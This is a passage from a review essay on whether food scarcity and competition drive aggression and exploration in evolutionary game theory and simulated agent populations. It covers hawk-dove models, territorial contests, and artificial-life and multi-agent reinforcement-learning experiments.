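At the stable share, hawks and doves both earn $\frac{V}{2}(1 - \frac{V}{C})$ on average. A contest becomes a fight only when both sides play hawk, so the share of contests that become fights is $(V/C)^2$. The next table gives the average payoff for three cases.

| Prize $V$ | Injury cost $C$ | Share playing hawk | Contests that become fights | Average payoff |
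|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 8 | 10 | 80% | 64% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 80% | 64% | 0.4 |

If food becomes scarce and each meal matters twice as much, $V$ rises from 4 to 8. The share of hawks doubles, but the average payoff falls. In a population made up only of doves, the average payoff would have risen from 2 to 4. With $C$ at 10, the average payoff climbs to 1.25 when $V$ is 5, then falls to zero when $V$ reaches 10. Above that, everyone plays hawk, and the average payoff, now $(V-C)/2$, rises with $V$.

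Halving the injury cost has the same effect on the number of hawks, and lowers the average payoff even more. At $V = 4$ and $C = 10$, injuries take away 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points per contest, and at $C = 5$ they take away 0.64 × 5 = 3.2. Milder injuries lead to so many more fights that the total harm doubles. Király and colleagues show that the hawk share multiplied by the injury cost always equals $V$, even when fighting ability evolves slowly, so fights become rarer as they become more dangerous.

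### Respect for ownership

The first comparison treats scarcity only as a rise in $V$ and assumes that the two animals cannot tell their positions apart. If one of them got there first and both know it, they can use a third strategy, which biologists call *bourgeois*, in which an animal plays hawk as the owner and dove as the intruder. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, showed that this strategy is stable when $V$ is less than $C$, even if owners fight no better than intruders and value the resource no more.

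Two bourgeois animals never fight. Each is the owner half the time, so each averages $V/2$. A hawk entering this population takes the prize from every intruder but has to fight every owner, so it averages $V/2 + (V-C)/4$. With $V = 4$ and $C = 10$, the bourgeois animals average 2, the hawk 0.5, and a dove 1. If $V$ doubles to 8, the bourgeois animals average 4 and the hawk 3.5. The same scarcity that raised the share of hawks from 40% to 80% in the original game causes no fights here, though it reduces the hawk's disadvantage from 1.5 to 0.5. Turchin and Burtsev's simulated agents evolved a similar strategy of attacking intruders in their own cell and ignoring their neighbours.

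The algebra works equally well for the opposite rule, in which owners always give up the resource to intruders. Few biologists think animals behave like this, which suggests the model is missing something.

Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argued that $V$ and $C$ depend on how the rest of the population behaves, so they cannot be fixed numbers. He defined $C$, the cost of losing, as the number of offspring an animal can expect if it retreats minus the number it can expect if it fights and loses. Suppose that only territory holders breed, territories last a long time, and vacancies are rare. If the population respects ownership, an intruder that retreats will almost certainly never breed, so it has very little to lose by fighting, even if it dies. Winning is also worth more, because the new owner can expect to keep the territory. $V$ is then at least as large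 as $C$, and intruders should fight. Grafen calls this the *desperado effect*.

The desperado effect applies to any rule that leaves some animals permanently on the losing side. Deferring to larger adults would create desperadoes because a small adult stays small, but deferring to older animals would not, because a young animal that avoids injury will one day be old. The effect also doesn't apply when territories are short-lived. Speckled wood butterflies occupy patches of sunlight on the forest floor. Within a couple of hours a patch may well have vanished and others appeared, so a butterfly that retreats loses little.

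Simulated foragers could be in either position. Where plants regrow in random cells, as in the energy-only world described earlier, an agent that gives up one plant has a fair chance of finding another, much like the butterfly. If all the food grew around a few permanent springs, an agent shut out of them would be a desperado. Quite different amounts of fighting could therefore evolve in the two worlds, even if both had the same amount of food per agent.

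*From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) models what happens when these costs and benefits change with the population. Non-breeders visit occupied territories, and a fight kills the loser with a fixed probability. If many non-breeders die fighting, the survivors face less competition for vacancies, so waiting becomes more attractive. Everyone fighting all the time, like Grafen's desperadoes, is still stable when non-breeders die young, owners live long, territories are hard to find and fights are fairly safe. When fights are riskier and more owners die, non-breeders can evolve to respect ownership always or most of the time.

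In Kokko and colleagues' model, a rule under which owners give way to intruders is still stable under some conditions, but they argue that it is harder for evolution to reach. When their simulations started from a population in which everyone fights, the population mostly either kept fighting or evolved toward respect for owners. They also found that a population in which neither owners nor intruders ever fight over a territory is never stable.

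### How much future there is to lose

Grafen's intruder has no future unless it wins. *The evolution of fatal fighting* (Enquist and Leimar, 1990) models contests that end only when one side gives up or dies, and finds that the value of the resource relative to the value of the future is an important influence on fighting. Maynard Smith and Price had already found that Hawk became the best strategy when retreating carried the same penalty as a serious injury, as if all of an animal's reproduction depended on a single battle. Raising the penalty for injury from 100 to 500, to represent a long-lived animal with many chances to mate, favoured even more caution than the penalty of 100 did.

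In Grossman and Mendoza's (2002) model in *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition*, scarcity leads people to put more time and effort into taking things from each other. They put in even more when they expect abundance later, even though they then have more to lose, because that expectation makes surviving until then more valuable.

I think the two results are compatible, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose a forager survives the shortage with probability $s_0$ if it goes without a contested meal and $s_1$ if it eats it, and will have $F$ offspring if it survives. If losing a fight means death, then $V = (s_1 - s_0)F$ and $C = s_0F$, so

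$$\frac{V}{C} = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{s_0}.$$

The value of the future cancels out of $V/C$, so whether fighting pays here depends on how badly the forager needs the meal. A meal that raises survival from 80% to 90% gives a hawk share of 12.5%. One that raises it from 20% to 60% gives $V/C = 2$, so everyone should fight.

The future matters again when it affects only $V$ or only $C$. If the prize is an immediate chance to mate and the danger is death, a better future raises only $C$ and makes animals more cautious. If the prize is survival and animals lose only effort by competing, a better future raises only $V$, as in Grossman and Mendoza's model. Knowing that resources are scarce isn't enough to determine which of these situations a population is in.

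### Food that isn't worth guarding

*The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (Brown, 1964) argues that competition favours aggression only where the scarce resource is *economically defendable*, meaning that the benefits of guarding it outweigh the time, energy, lost opportunities and risk of injury. Brandt's cormorants feed only at sea, where guarding a feeding area is impractical, so however hungry they are, they defend only the nest and a few feet around it. Sage grouse could guard food on land, but there is enough for everyone during the breeding season, so guarding it would waste time. The males compete fiercely for females instead.

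The same reasoning implies that very poor food isn't worth guarding either, although Brown does not say so explicitly. For example, suppose two foragers share a patch equally unless one guards it, guarding uses 2 units of food per step, and a forager can eat at most 8 units per step.

- If the patch grows 3 units per step, guarding raises the owner's intake from 1.5 to 3, which isn't enough to cover the 2 units it uses up.
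- If the patch grows 10 units, guarding raises the owner's intake from 5 to 8, and is worth it.
- If the patch grows 20 units, both foragers can eat their fill, and guarding gains nothing.

Making food scarcer could therefore increase aggression where food is plentiful and reduce it where food is already scarce. An experimenter who compared only two levels of food might find either result and mistake it for a general rule.

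### When thieves run short of victims

Scarcity can also reduce $V$ directly by leaving rivals with little to take. *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations* (Requejo and Camacho, 2011) simulated about 10,000 individuals that receive a resource from their environment and split in two once they have stored enough. "Defectors" also spend a fixed amount of the resource to steal from whomever they meet, while "cooperators" never steal. Nobody is injured. Individuals meet at random and cannot remember or recognise each other, so cooperators do not benefit from grouping together.

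If every victim had plenty, stealing would always yield more than it cost, and the defectors would take over. With a limited supply, many cooperators hold less than a thief could carry off. More thieves make the cooperators poorer, which shrinks the average haul. When deaths are rare compared with encounters, the population settles where the haul just covers the cost of stealing, and the two types can coexist indefinitely. Requejo and Camacho estimate the share of cooperators as

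$$\rho = \frac{E_c}{E_r - E_r^2/2E_s},$$

where $E_c$ is the cost of a theft, $E_r$ the most a thief can take, and $E_s$ the store at which an individual splits. If a theft costs 200 units and can yield up to 400, and individuals split at 1,000, about 62% of the population cooperates. The formula is only a rough guide, but it agrees qualitatively with the simulations. If stealing costs enough, the cooperators take over completely, and if it costs very little, the defectors do.

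This result may not carry over to simulated foragers, for two reasons. First, the thieves incur a loss before they know what a victim has, so agents that could see a neighbour's stores might avoid the losses that keep thieves in check. Second, the resource in this model affects only reproduction, and individuals die at random. Requejo and Camacho found no coexistence in an earlier model in which running out of resources could also kill individuals. Foragers that starve, like those of Bejjani and colleagues, are closer to that earlier model.

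### A fight inside a larger game

All of these models leave out most of what a forager does between contests. Scheutz's *Cross-level Interactions Between Conflict Resolution and Survival Games* places the contests in a world where agents search for food, copy themselves when they have enough energy, and die when they run out. When agents come close to each other, each decides in every round whether to stay or leave. An agent uses 50 units of energy per round if it stays and 350 if it leaves, and a food item provides 800. "Aggressive" agents always stay, so a contest between two of them continues until one runs out of energy.

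For each pairing of agent kinds, Scheutz ran 40 simulations of 10,000 cycles, starting with 25 agents of each kind. Aggressive agents did worst, with no survivors against any other kind. Each agent steers by adding up attractions and repulsions, and Scheutz then made Aggressive agents steer away from their own kind, without changing how they fought. With a repulsion of 10, some survived. With a repulsion of 20, they outperformed every other kind he tested, including the previous winners, which yielded to more determined opponents and took turns winning.

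This works because, in the hawk-dove table, a hawk that never meets another hawk earns $V$ in every contest, while a dove averages at most $V/2$. The size of the injury penalty doesn't matter, because such a hawk is never injured. The comparison was somewhat lopsided, since Scheutz did not let the rivals adjust their movement in these tests, and he chose the repulsion himself instead of letting it evolve. So we can't conclude that evolving agents would find this solution, or that it would last if their rivals adapted too. But the comparison does show that strategies that do better in a contest may not be better for survival.

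*Evolution of defense against depletion of local food resources* (Hinsch, Pen and Komdeur, 2012) found similar reversals when aggression could evolve from a peaceful start. The foragers compete by eating the food around each other, and the program replaces whatever they eat. In the simplest version, aggression evolved only when food grew in patches. It was also lower in denser populations, where each forager had less food available. The scarcity example would suggest the opposite.

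In a version where contestants could tell their roles apart, letting losers choose how far to run reversed the effect of patches. Losers in a patch stayed nearby, so the winner gained little by driving them off, and aggression disappeared. Where food was spread evenly, losers ran far away, and aggression became worthwhile unless the population was dense.

The formula $V/C$ remains a good guide when only the prize or the injury changes and animals still meet at random. It is much less useful for predicting how an evolving population will respond to a food shortage, because a shortage can change the prize, the harm from losing and who meets whom, and the population's response can change them again. Knowing only that food is scarce therefore isn't enough to predict whether fighting will increase or decrease. Before applying the formula to a simulated world, a researcher would need to measure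 how many descendants agents leave after winning, losing and walking away, and keep measuring as the population evolves.

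## Do simulated populations evolve aggression when food is scarce?

Agents have evolved to attack one another in several simulated worlds where food limits the population. This doesn't show that scarcity caused the attacks, because food limits the population in nearly every world of this kind, including the peaceful ones. To test the effect of scarcity, researchers have to vary the food supply in worlds where agents can attack, and few have done so. Turchin and Burtsev did, and found that a poor food supply prevented one kind of aggression but not another.

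### Starting without any tendency to attack

The agents live on a 30 × 30 grid of cells whose opposite edges join, so an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the other. According to The Panda's Thumb, each cell receives a fixed amount of food at regular intervals, whatever happens there. Any number of agents can share a cell, so they can run short of food but not space. An agent senses the food and other agents in its own cell, the cell ahead and the cells to either side, but not behind it. It also senses how much it has stored, so it can respond to its own hunger.

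A single layer of weights connects these senses to the agent's actions, and mutations at division can connect any sense to any action. The first agents only moved toward food, ate it and divided. Everything except eating uses up part of an agent's store. A dividing agent gives half its store to its offspring, which starts in the same cell and competes with its parent for the next delivery of food.

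When agents could not recognise each other's families, the population evolved hawks, doves and bourgeois agents. The hawks crossed into neighbouring cells to attack and took their victims' resources, while the doves tried to get away from other agents.

The bourgeois strategy of guarding one's own cell evolved only when cells received more than a critical supply of food. Below that level, a cell could not support an agent that stayed and reproduced there, and only hawks and doves evolved. Above it, bourgeois agents came to dominate. This fits Brown's argument that animals guard only what is worth the effort. A cell that can't keep its owner alive isn't worth guarding, although the resources that a passing agent carries may still be worth stealing.

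It is harder to say which of these worlds was more aggressive, because the strategies that evolved don't show how much fighting there was. In the poor world, some agents went looking for victims. In the rich one, most agents were prepared to attack, but only at home, and if nearly everyone stays at home there may be few intruders to fight. To compare the amount of fighting, one would have to count the attacks per agent at each level of food.

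### Relatives and strangers

In other runs, agents could also sense a *heritable marker*, a visible label that passes from parent to offspring. Each marker is a string of ten integers, and an agent senses how far another agent's marker $n$ is from its own marker $m$:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}(m_i - n_i)^2}$$

Two markers that differ by 3 in one position and by 4 in another are 5 apart. This distance has no built-in meaning, so agents start with no tendency to treat similar and dissimilar neighbours differently, and any such tendency has to evolve.

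Three strategies evolved. "Cooperative doves" ignored strangers but left a cell when they found relatives in it, which kept relatives from competing for the same food. "Ravens" also made way for relatives but attacked strangers. "Starlings" lived in groups with their relatives and attacked intruders together, much as real starlings mob a hawk.

Food per cell also affected which strategies could evolve. Starlings, which defended jointly, could evolve only where a cell could feed several agents. In poorer worlds, ravens could still evolve, and they helped their relatives by keeping out of their way. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) predicts something similar for learning agents rewarded for spreading their genes.

 

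In the paper's example, type A shares 60% of its genes with each of types B and C, which share only 20% with each other. When food is plentiful, all three should cooperate. When the population nears the limit its food can support, cooperation may be worthwhile only between agents that share more than half their genes, so B and C would probably learn to attack each other while A kept cooperating with both. Nobody has yet tested this prediction, but ravens roughly fit it.

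Repulsion made Scheutz's aggressive agents successful in his contests, but it wasn't clear that evolution would produce it. Ravens evolved something close to it, which reduces that doubt. They avoid agents with markers like their own, whereas Scheutz's agents avoided others that fought as they did, but in a lineage of attackers the two rules would often have the same effect.

No population evolved to hunt in packs, probably because the agents had no action for traveling as a group. Evolution could combine the elementary actions in ways nobody had specified, but it could not create new ones.

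Burtsev (2005), in *Artificial Life Meets Anthropology*, compared a model of this type with data on aggression in egalitarian societies. The model assumes heritable markers, a limited resource and interactions between neighbours. Burtsev concluded that these assumptions are acceptable as major factors in the social evolution of such societies. The comparison can't support a much stronger claim. If a model reproduces a pattern found in human societies, its assumptions may be enough to produce the pattern, but people could have arrived at it another way, such as through marriage alliances or memories of old wrongs.

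*Violence and Revenge in Egalitarian Societies* (Younger, 2005) simulates 100 agents that can share, steal and have offspring on a 20 × 20 landscape with five food sources. Violence and revenge made the population less likely to survive. Selection could still preserve them, because an attack can benefit the attacker while harming the population as a whole.

### Killing for food in a large world

Bejjani and colleagues ran attack experiments with far more agents. The material a victim drops when it dies includes biomass, which agents' bodies are made of. Every agent needs a fixed amount of biomass to exist and must collect more to reproduce. The total in the world never changes, so biomass inside one agent is unavailable to the others until that agent dies. In one set of runs, living agents held about 37% of the total, so a neighbour was a substantial store of food as well as a rival.

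The researchers compared populations that could see a 7 × 7 patch around them with populations that were blind, in worlds of four sizes, with four runs of each. The next table gives the share of all actions that were attacks and the average number of agents killed per attack. It omits one run of blind agents in the smallest world, in which the attack rate rose sharply as the population died out.

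| World | Attacks, sighted | Kills per attack, sighted | Attacks, blind | Kills per attack, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 1.1% | 0.78 | 1.1% | 0.86 |
| 256 × 256 | 1.4% | 0.76 | 2.1% | 0.69 |
| 512 × 512 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 1.5% | 0.73 | 6.5% | 0.24 |

Bejjani and colleagues interpret the sighted agents' rare but deadly attacks as specialised predation. Simple arithmetic supports part of this interpretation and complicates the rest.

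An agent has nine possible actions, one of which is attack. The first agents have random weights, so on average about one action in nine, or 11%, should be an attack. Selection reduced this to around 1.5% in sighted populations, presumably because most early attacks hit nothing and wasted energy. Turchin and Burtsev's agents, by contrast, started with no attacks and evolved some. In both experiments, selection left some aggression in place.

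The sighted agents' world was violent even at an attack rate of 1.5%. If each agent attacks on 1.5% of steps and each attack kills 0.75 agents on average, about 1.1% of the population dies from attacks at every step. In a stable population, the average life could last no more than about 90 steps. For blind agents in the 512 × 512 world, the same calculation gives a death rate of 1.7% per step. These estimates are approximate because they multiply two long-run averages, but they suggest that vision reduced killing while making each attack more effective.

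It is less certain that sighted agents aim well, because much of the difference in kills per attack between sighted and blind agents could come from how crowded their worlds were. An attack covers nine cells. In the 512 × 512 world, sighted populations averaged about 16,300 agents, so nine random cells would contain 0.56 agents on average. Blind populations were less than half that size, which lowers the average to 0.25. Sighted agents killed about a third more per attack than their random average, and blind agents killed about 50% more than theirs.

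The benchmark is probably unfair to the sighted agents. Blind agents sometimes gathered in clusters, where any attack is likely to hit another agent. Sighted agents almost never clustered, and may have evolved to avoid each other. If they kept apart, a random attack would have killed fewer than 0.56 agents on average. A better test would compare how often sighted agents attack with and without a target within reach.

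Results with different fields of view are consistent with agents aiming their attacks. Agents with a 3 × 3 view behaved much like blind ones, and a 9 × 9 view was little better than a 7 × 7 view. A 3 × 3 view centred on the agent covers only three of the nine cells an attack hits, while a 7 × 7 view covers all nine.

World size affected blind agents much more than sighted ones. Blind agents attacked about six times as often in the largest world as in the smallest, and their kills per attack fell by more than two thirds. The sighted populations also varied less between runs. In the 512 × 512 world, their kills per attack ranged from 0.73 to 0.78, compared with 0.24 to 0.46 for the blind populations. There were only four runs, but such close agreement makes it unlikely that the sighted agents' behaviour was a fluke. Bejjani and colleagues report when long-distance foraging began in each run,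 but not when predation did, so it isn't clear how quickly the attack rate reached its final level.

### When attacks do less damage

The best evidence that selection maintained these attacks comes from experiments that weakened them. In the standard world, an attack removes 10 health points, an agent's maximum. Bejjani and colleagues also ran sighted populations with attacks that removed only 5 or 2.5 points. At half strength, agents attacked much less often and killed fewer victims per attack. The populations grew larger, and agents spent more time moving and eating. Quarter-strength attacks shifted these results only slightly further in the same direction.

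Agents attacked more in versions where attacking was more beneficial. Mutation alone could explain a low attack rate, since it constantly produces some agents with a tendency to attack. But it doesn't explain the drop at half strength, because mutation worked the same way in every version.

Weaker attacks reduce the gain from fighting in this simulation as well as the danger, because the attacker gets food only if the victim dies. A half-strength attack still kills a newborn, which starts with 5 health points, but a healthy adult survives and can leave, heal or strike back. In the hawk-dove game, by contrast, the winner gets the prize whether or not the loser is badly hurt. Halving the injury from a lost fight therefore only makes fighting safer, and hawks become more common. The effect of less harmful weapons on aggression thus depends on whether attackers gain from the harm itself.

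In another experiment, newborns started with 1 health point instead of 5, and agents healed more slowly. These populations attacked less often and moved slightly more, perhaps because young agents had to concentrate on foraging to grow. The lower starting health didn't make victims easier to kill, because a full-strength attack kills any agent. This is the study's closest test of hardship among agents that can attack, and hardship reduced aggression. But the food supply stayed the same, so the result doesn't show how a shortage would affect aggression.

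### Greed without violence

Agents can also compete by eating faster. Hamon and colleagues' agents can stay still or move in four directions, but they cannot attack. They can share a cell, so they can't keep a rival off food by standing on it. Any increase in competition has to show up in how much they eat and where they go.

An agent can benefit from leaving some food uneaten in this world because food spreads. In the most fertile part of the map, food is about forty times as likely to grow in a cell next to existing food as in an isolated cell. Each item adds 1 unit of energy, which lasts 40 steps because an agent loses 0.025 units per step. An agent can store at most 3 units, so it gains nothing by eating when its store is full. A lone agent can do well by waiting beside a patch and eating occasionally. Waiting is riskier once a rival arrives, because the rival may eat the food and with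 it the source of future food.

Hamon and colleagues tested whether agents respond to this risk by putting evolved agents in small test worlds with reproduction switched off and on. With reproduction on, new agents began to appear after 20 steps, and average consumption per agent rose at every food level tested. After the initial rise, the group slowed down again, and its members tended to spread out and stay near food without eating it.

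The initial rise looks like a conditional response to competition, and the later slowdown suggests that crowding doesn't make these agents permanently greedy. But the newcomers descended from the agents already there, and an agent that leaves food for its offspring may spread its genes by doing so. Hamon and colleagues propose studying whether this kind of selection reduces greed. A test with unrelated newcomers would help show whether the slowdown depends on kinship.

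The longer runs also show that greed can cause scarcity. In the most closely analysed run, the early population ate the abundant starting food until most of the map was bare, with a few rich patches left in the corners. Agents that waited beside food could live on those patches, while others kept travelling. In another run, the patches disappeared too, and nearly all the survivors were travellers living on isolated items. A difference in food between two evolving populations may therefore result from their behaviour, so it can't by itself explain that behaviour.

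### Sharing on rich patches, keeping on poor ones

In *The Dynamics of Cooperation versus Competition*, Witkowski and Nitschke (2018) divided the same total of 10,000 food units among either 100 or 1,000 patches and let populations of 1,000 agents evolve for 100,000 steps. Each agent's neural network produced a number between 0 and 1 that set how much of its gathered food the agent shared with others nearby. "Competition" in this study means keeping food, not attacking other agents.

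With 100 patches, the population split into two groups. One averaged 0.62 on the sharing scale and gathered on rich patches, while the other averaged 0.35 and lived mostly on poorer ones. The population did not split when the food was spread over 1,000 patches. Average relatedness did not rise as cooperation increased, so greater relatedness doesn't seem to explain the sharing.

The researchers describe the results as preliminary, and it is unclear whether local scarcity made agents selfish. Agents moved at random, and offspring started at random locations, so a selfish agent could not look for a poor patch or pass its position on to its young. The agents' networks may have reacted to the richness of their surroundings, in which case the same kind of agent might share in one place and not in another. Or sharers and non-sharers may have been different agents that survived better in different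 places. Moving the same agent from a poor patch to a rich one would distinguish these explanations.

### More food can mean more agents

Experiments on scarcity face a further difficulty, which is that a population grows when its food supply does. Suppose the world supplies $F$ units of food per step to $N$ agents, and an agent needs a share of $e$ units per step to survive and replace itself. The population grows while $F/N$ is above $e$ and shrinks while it is below, so it settles near

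$$N^* = \frac{F}{e}.$$

Each agent's share at that point is $F/N^* = e$, whatever the value of $F$. If the supply doubles, the population eventually doubles too, and each agent is about as short of food as before. The agents also live closer together, so they meet more potential victims. A richer world might therefore evolve more aggression without any change in hunger. But if agents often kill each other, the population may stay below this limit, leaving more food for each survivor. Populations grew larger when Bejjani and colleagues weakened the attack, which is consistent with this.

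The formula leaves out a good deal, but the results of their experiments with agents that could not attack were consistent with it. Populations that started with 128 to 8,192 agents reached similar sizes within 50,000 steps. The amount of food had a larger effect. When the share of cells that started with biomass rose eightfold, from 1/16 to 1/2, the average peak population rose about 3.3 times, from 1,608 to 5,353, excluding runs that died out. The number of food sites per agent therefore rose by a factor of about 2.4, so population growth absorbed much of the extra food, but not all of it.

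When predators are present, extra food can leave fewer prey alive. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) compares three rates of food regrowth. The world with the fastest regrowth had the most predators and the fewest prey. In the world with the slowest regrowth, more of the prey evolved to find the company of other prey unrewarding, possibly because foraging alone mattered more than the protection of a group. Food shortage therefore seems to have favoured avoiding rivals, much as Turchin and Burtsev's doves and ravens avoided their relatives.

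The predators in this study hunt prey from the start, so the study can't show how attacking first evolves. Extinctions also limit the comparison, because the results describe only the populations that survived. The researchers had to run the richest world 13 times to get five usable runs.

Newer simulations also do not directly test whether scarcity causes aggression to evolve. In *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), agents gain energy through combat, and staying alive takes more energy once the population passes 800. But the study mainly compares ways of updating neural networks and passing them on. It also gives extra energy to species with three members or fewer, which protects rare strategies that might otherwise disappear. *The Energy Society* (2026) does vary scarcity, by halving the number of jobs available to agents run by language models. Some agents coped better than before, but none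 of them evolved.

### Which experiments changed the food

The table sorts the main experiments by whether agents could attack and what the researchers varied. It includes the foraging model by Hinsch and colleagues described in the discussion of game theory.

| Experiment | Could agents attack? | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Burtsev | Yes | Food per cell, and whether agents could sense markers |
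| Hinsch and colleagues | Yes | Population density, and how food was spread |
| Bejjani and colleagues, attack experiments | Yes | Vision, world size, attack strength and health |
| Bejjani and colleagues, food experiments | No | Starting biomass, and how fast energy grew |
| Hamon and colleagues | No | Food in the test worlds, and whether agents could reproduce |
| Witkowski and Nitschke | No, but they could refuse to share | How food was spread |

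Only the studies in the first two rows varied food per agent or per cell and also allowed aggression to evolve from nothing. Neither supports a simple rule that hungrier populations fight more. Hinsch and colleagues found less aggression in denser populations, where each forager had less to eat. Turchin and Burtsev found that cells with little food prevented agents from defending territories, but roaming attackers could still evolve. The attack experiments of Bejjani and colleagues show that predation can persist in a very large population with limited food, but not whether more food would have made it rarer.

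The simulator that Bejjani and colleagues built already has the settings for a direct test. A researcher could switch attacks on, run populations at several rates of energy growth, and count attacks per agent and per encounter. The count per encounter matters because agents in a richer world will probably meet more often. A second set of runs could remove agents at random to keep density the same at every level of food. If scarcity favours fighting by making each meal more valuable, attacks per encounter should be highest in the poorest world. If Brown's reasoning about defence applies, they should peak at some intermediate level, where food is worth guarding but not so plentiful that guarding is pointless.

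The researcher could then move evolved agents from each world into small test worlds with more or less food, as Hamon and colleagues did for greed. If agents attacked more as soon as food ran short, they would have evolved to respond to scarcity with aggression. If agents from poor worlds attacked more than agents from rich ones in the same test world, scarcity would have made them more aggressive in general.

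## Does competition select for exploration?

A forager with hungry neighbours can fight them for food or look for food elsewhere. Suppose it knows a patch that yields 5 units per step. A second patch, which it has never visited, is equally likely to yield 8 units per step or nothing, and its yield never changes. With one step left, the forager should stay, because the unknown patch averages only 4 units. With ten steps left, it can try the unknown patch once and then choose. Half the time it finds 8 units, stays, and collects 80 over the ten steps. Otherwise it finds nothing, goes back, and collects 45 over the remaining nine steps. On average it collects 62.5 units, compared with 50 if it never leaves.

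If rivals move onto the known patch and halve its yield to 2.5, exploring pays even with one step left. More generally, with $n$ steps left and a known patch that yields $k$ per step, one try is worthwhile if

$$k < \frac{8n}{n+1}.$$

The threshold is 4 with one step left and about 7.3 with ten.

Competition favors exploration only if it is stronger at home than elsewhere. If rivals halve the yield of both patches, a forager with one step left should stay, as it would if there were none, and the gain from exploring over ten steps falls from 12.5 units to 6.25. A trip that uses 10 units of energy would then be worth making without rivals but not with them.

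### Spreading out to match the food

The *ideal free distribution* is ecologists' standard model of how competitors should divide themselves between patches. It predicts that the share of animals in each patch will equal that patch's share of the food. For example, suppose 100 foragers live on two patches that supply 70 and 30 units of food per step. If 90 of them crowd into the richer patch, they get about 0.8 units each while the other ten get 3, so some of the 90 should move. Once the split is 70 to 30, everyone gets 1 unit and nobody gains by moving.

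*Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* compared this prediction with populations evolved in Polyworld, a simulated world where agents steer by sight. The world had two bands of food separated by bare ground, and the researchers controlled the share of new food each band received. When the bands were equal in size and one received 70% of the food, it held 70% of the agents in the two bands. At 80% of the food it held 76%, and at 90% it held 90%. The researchers did not program the agents to spread out. They did give the founders a tendency to approach food, but populations that started from random genomes ended up much the same.

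In another version, the program replaced each eaten item in the band it came from, and nearly all the agents gathered in the richer band. The researchers think this happened because an agent was always more likely to find food there, however many others had moved in. This suggests that foragers disperse because their rivals use up food, and not merely because rivals are present.

It is less clear that these agents were exploring. They could see any distance unless something blocked the view, so they could head straight for food they had already seen. Usually no more than about 5% of them were well away from both bands at any time. The result is better evidence that competition spreads agents across visible options than that it makes them search for new ones.

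The model also implies that competition stops encouraging movement once the agents are well spread out. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that in learning systems, population pressure leads agents to seek new data, but only to the extent that competition forces them to.

### Learners pushed outward by crowding

In the late 2010s, several groups of machine-learning researchers used competition to make reinforcement-learning agents explore. Their results therefore concern learning under competition rather than natural selection.

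*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) provides the cleanest comparison. In its game, each agent is a young clam that can swim around a map until it chooses to settle permanently. A settled clam grows a shell and earns reward by filtering food. Richer feeding spots are more than ten steps from the start, too far to see.

A clam that learns alone does badly at this game. Settling one step earlier always gives it one more step of feeding, so the learning algorithm pushes it toward settling immediately. It would have to make many apparently wasteful moves before discovering anything better.

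In a crowd, clams that settle immediately do badly because clams whose shells touch get no food. They therefore learn to spread out, and eventually some reach the rich spots. Leibo and colleagues also let the size of each crowd change, assigning more clams to the maps where clams had earned more reward.

The researchers then tested every clam alone. Those trained mostly in crowds swam to the rich spots, while those trained alone settled immediately. A third group, trained alone with an extra reward for reaching views they had failed to predict (a curiosity bonus), found the rich spots only occasionally. Clams always trained in crowds of 32 also learned to reach them, though less reliably, and later went back to settling immediately.

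I find this fairly convincing evidence that competition can lead agents to places they would not otherwise find, because the first two groups used the same learning settings. The crowd-trained clams kept swimming out when there was nobody to avoid, but the rich spots were still there, so swimming out was still rewarding even if it might also suggest a drive to explore. Testing for a drive would have required removing those spots and giving the clams a chance to notice they were gone.

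In *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019), agents look for food and water on a map modelled on online role-playing games, and can attack each other. They receive a reward of 1 for each step they survive. An eaten food tile has a 2.5% chance per step of growing back, so it stays bare for 40 steps on average. On a fixed map, larger populations covered more ground, and Suarez and colleagues concluded that competition was the only reason agents learned to explore.

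That conclusion seems too strong to me. Map coverage describes the whole population, and 100 agents wandering at random would cover more ground than ten. Training on one fixed map also lets agents learn good routes in advance, so a long journey may only take them to places whose value they already know. When the map varied, agents had to discover where things were. Populations of every size then explored adequately, and population size had a much weaker effect.

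Suarez and colleagues also varied the number of separate populations, each with its own neural network. A single population tended to follow one path deep into the map. Eight populations took many shorter paths and settled in different regions, apparently to avoid each other, as one would expect of agents looking for uncrowded food. *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) reports these findings from the same experiments, so it doesn't add independent support.

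### New strategies in hide-and-seek

Agents can also explore by trying new ways of acting. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), a study from OpenAI, two teams play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders earn 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them, while seekers get the opposite score. Neither team earns points for touching the objects.

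At first the agents just ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes. After about 75 million more, the seekers had learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. The researchers expected no new strategies after this, but by 380 million games in all, seekers were climbing onto boxes and riding them to the shelters, and the hiders began locking the boxes too. This is an autocurriculum of the kind Ngo described.

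Baker and colleagues compared these agents with others rewarded directly for exploring. One bonus counted how often an agent had been in each situation and rewarded it for reaching rare ones. When "situation" meant only where the boxes were, agents moved around and pushed boxes a great deal. When it included everything the agents could observe, they moved much less and pushed boxes even less. A second bonus, designed for complicated observations, did only slightly better. The researchers concluded that agents rewarded for exploring need someone to specify which features of the world are interesting, while competition provides that guidance without human input.

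Because the comparison used movement as a rough measure of meaningful activity, the researchers also trained agents from each background on five new tasks. The agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than the others on three, which involved remembering a starting point, finding the right order for locking boxes, and placing boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the bonus-trained agents at tracking hidden objects, and they learned to build shelters slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch. Competition had taught them many strategies without giving them a general ability to explore new problems.

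The agents themselves may not have been exploring. In this kind of learning, agents take somewhat random actions during training, and the algorithm reinforces the ones that work. A trained hider that builds a shelter is using a method that already works. The search over hundreds of millions of games could have produced agents with no interest in anything new. Mutation and selection can similarly search through policies without producing curious agents.

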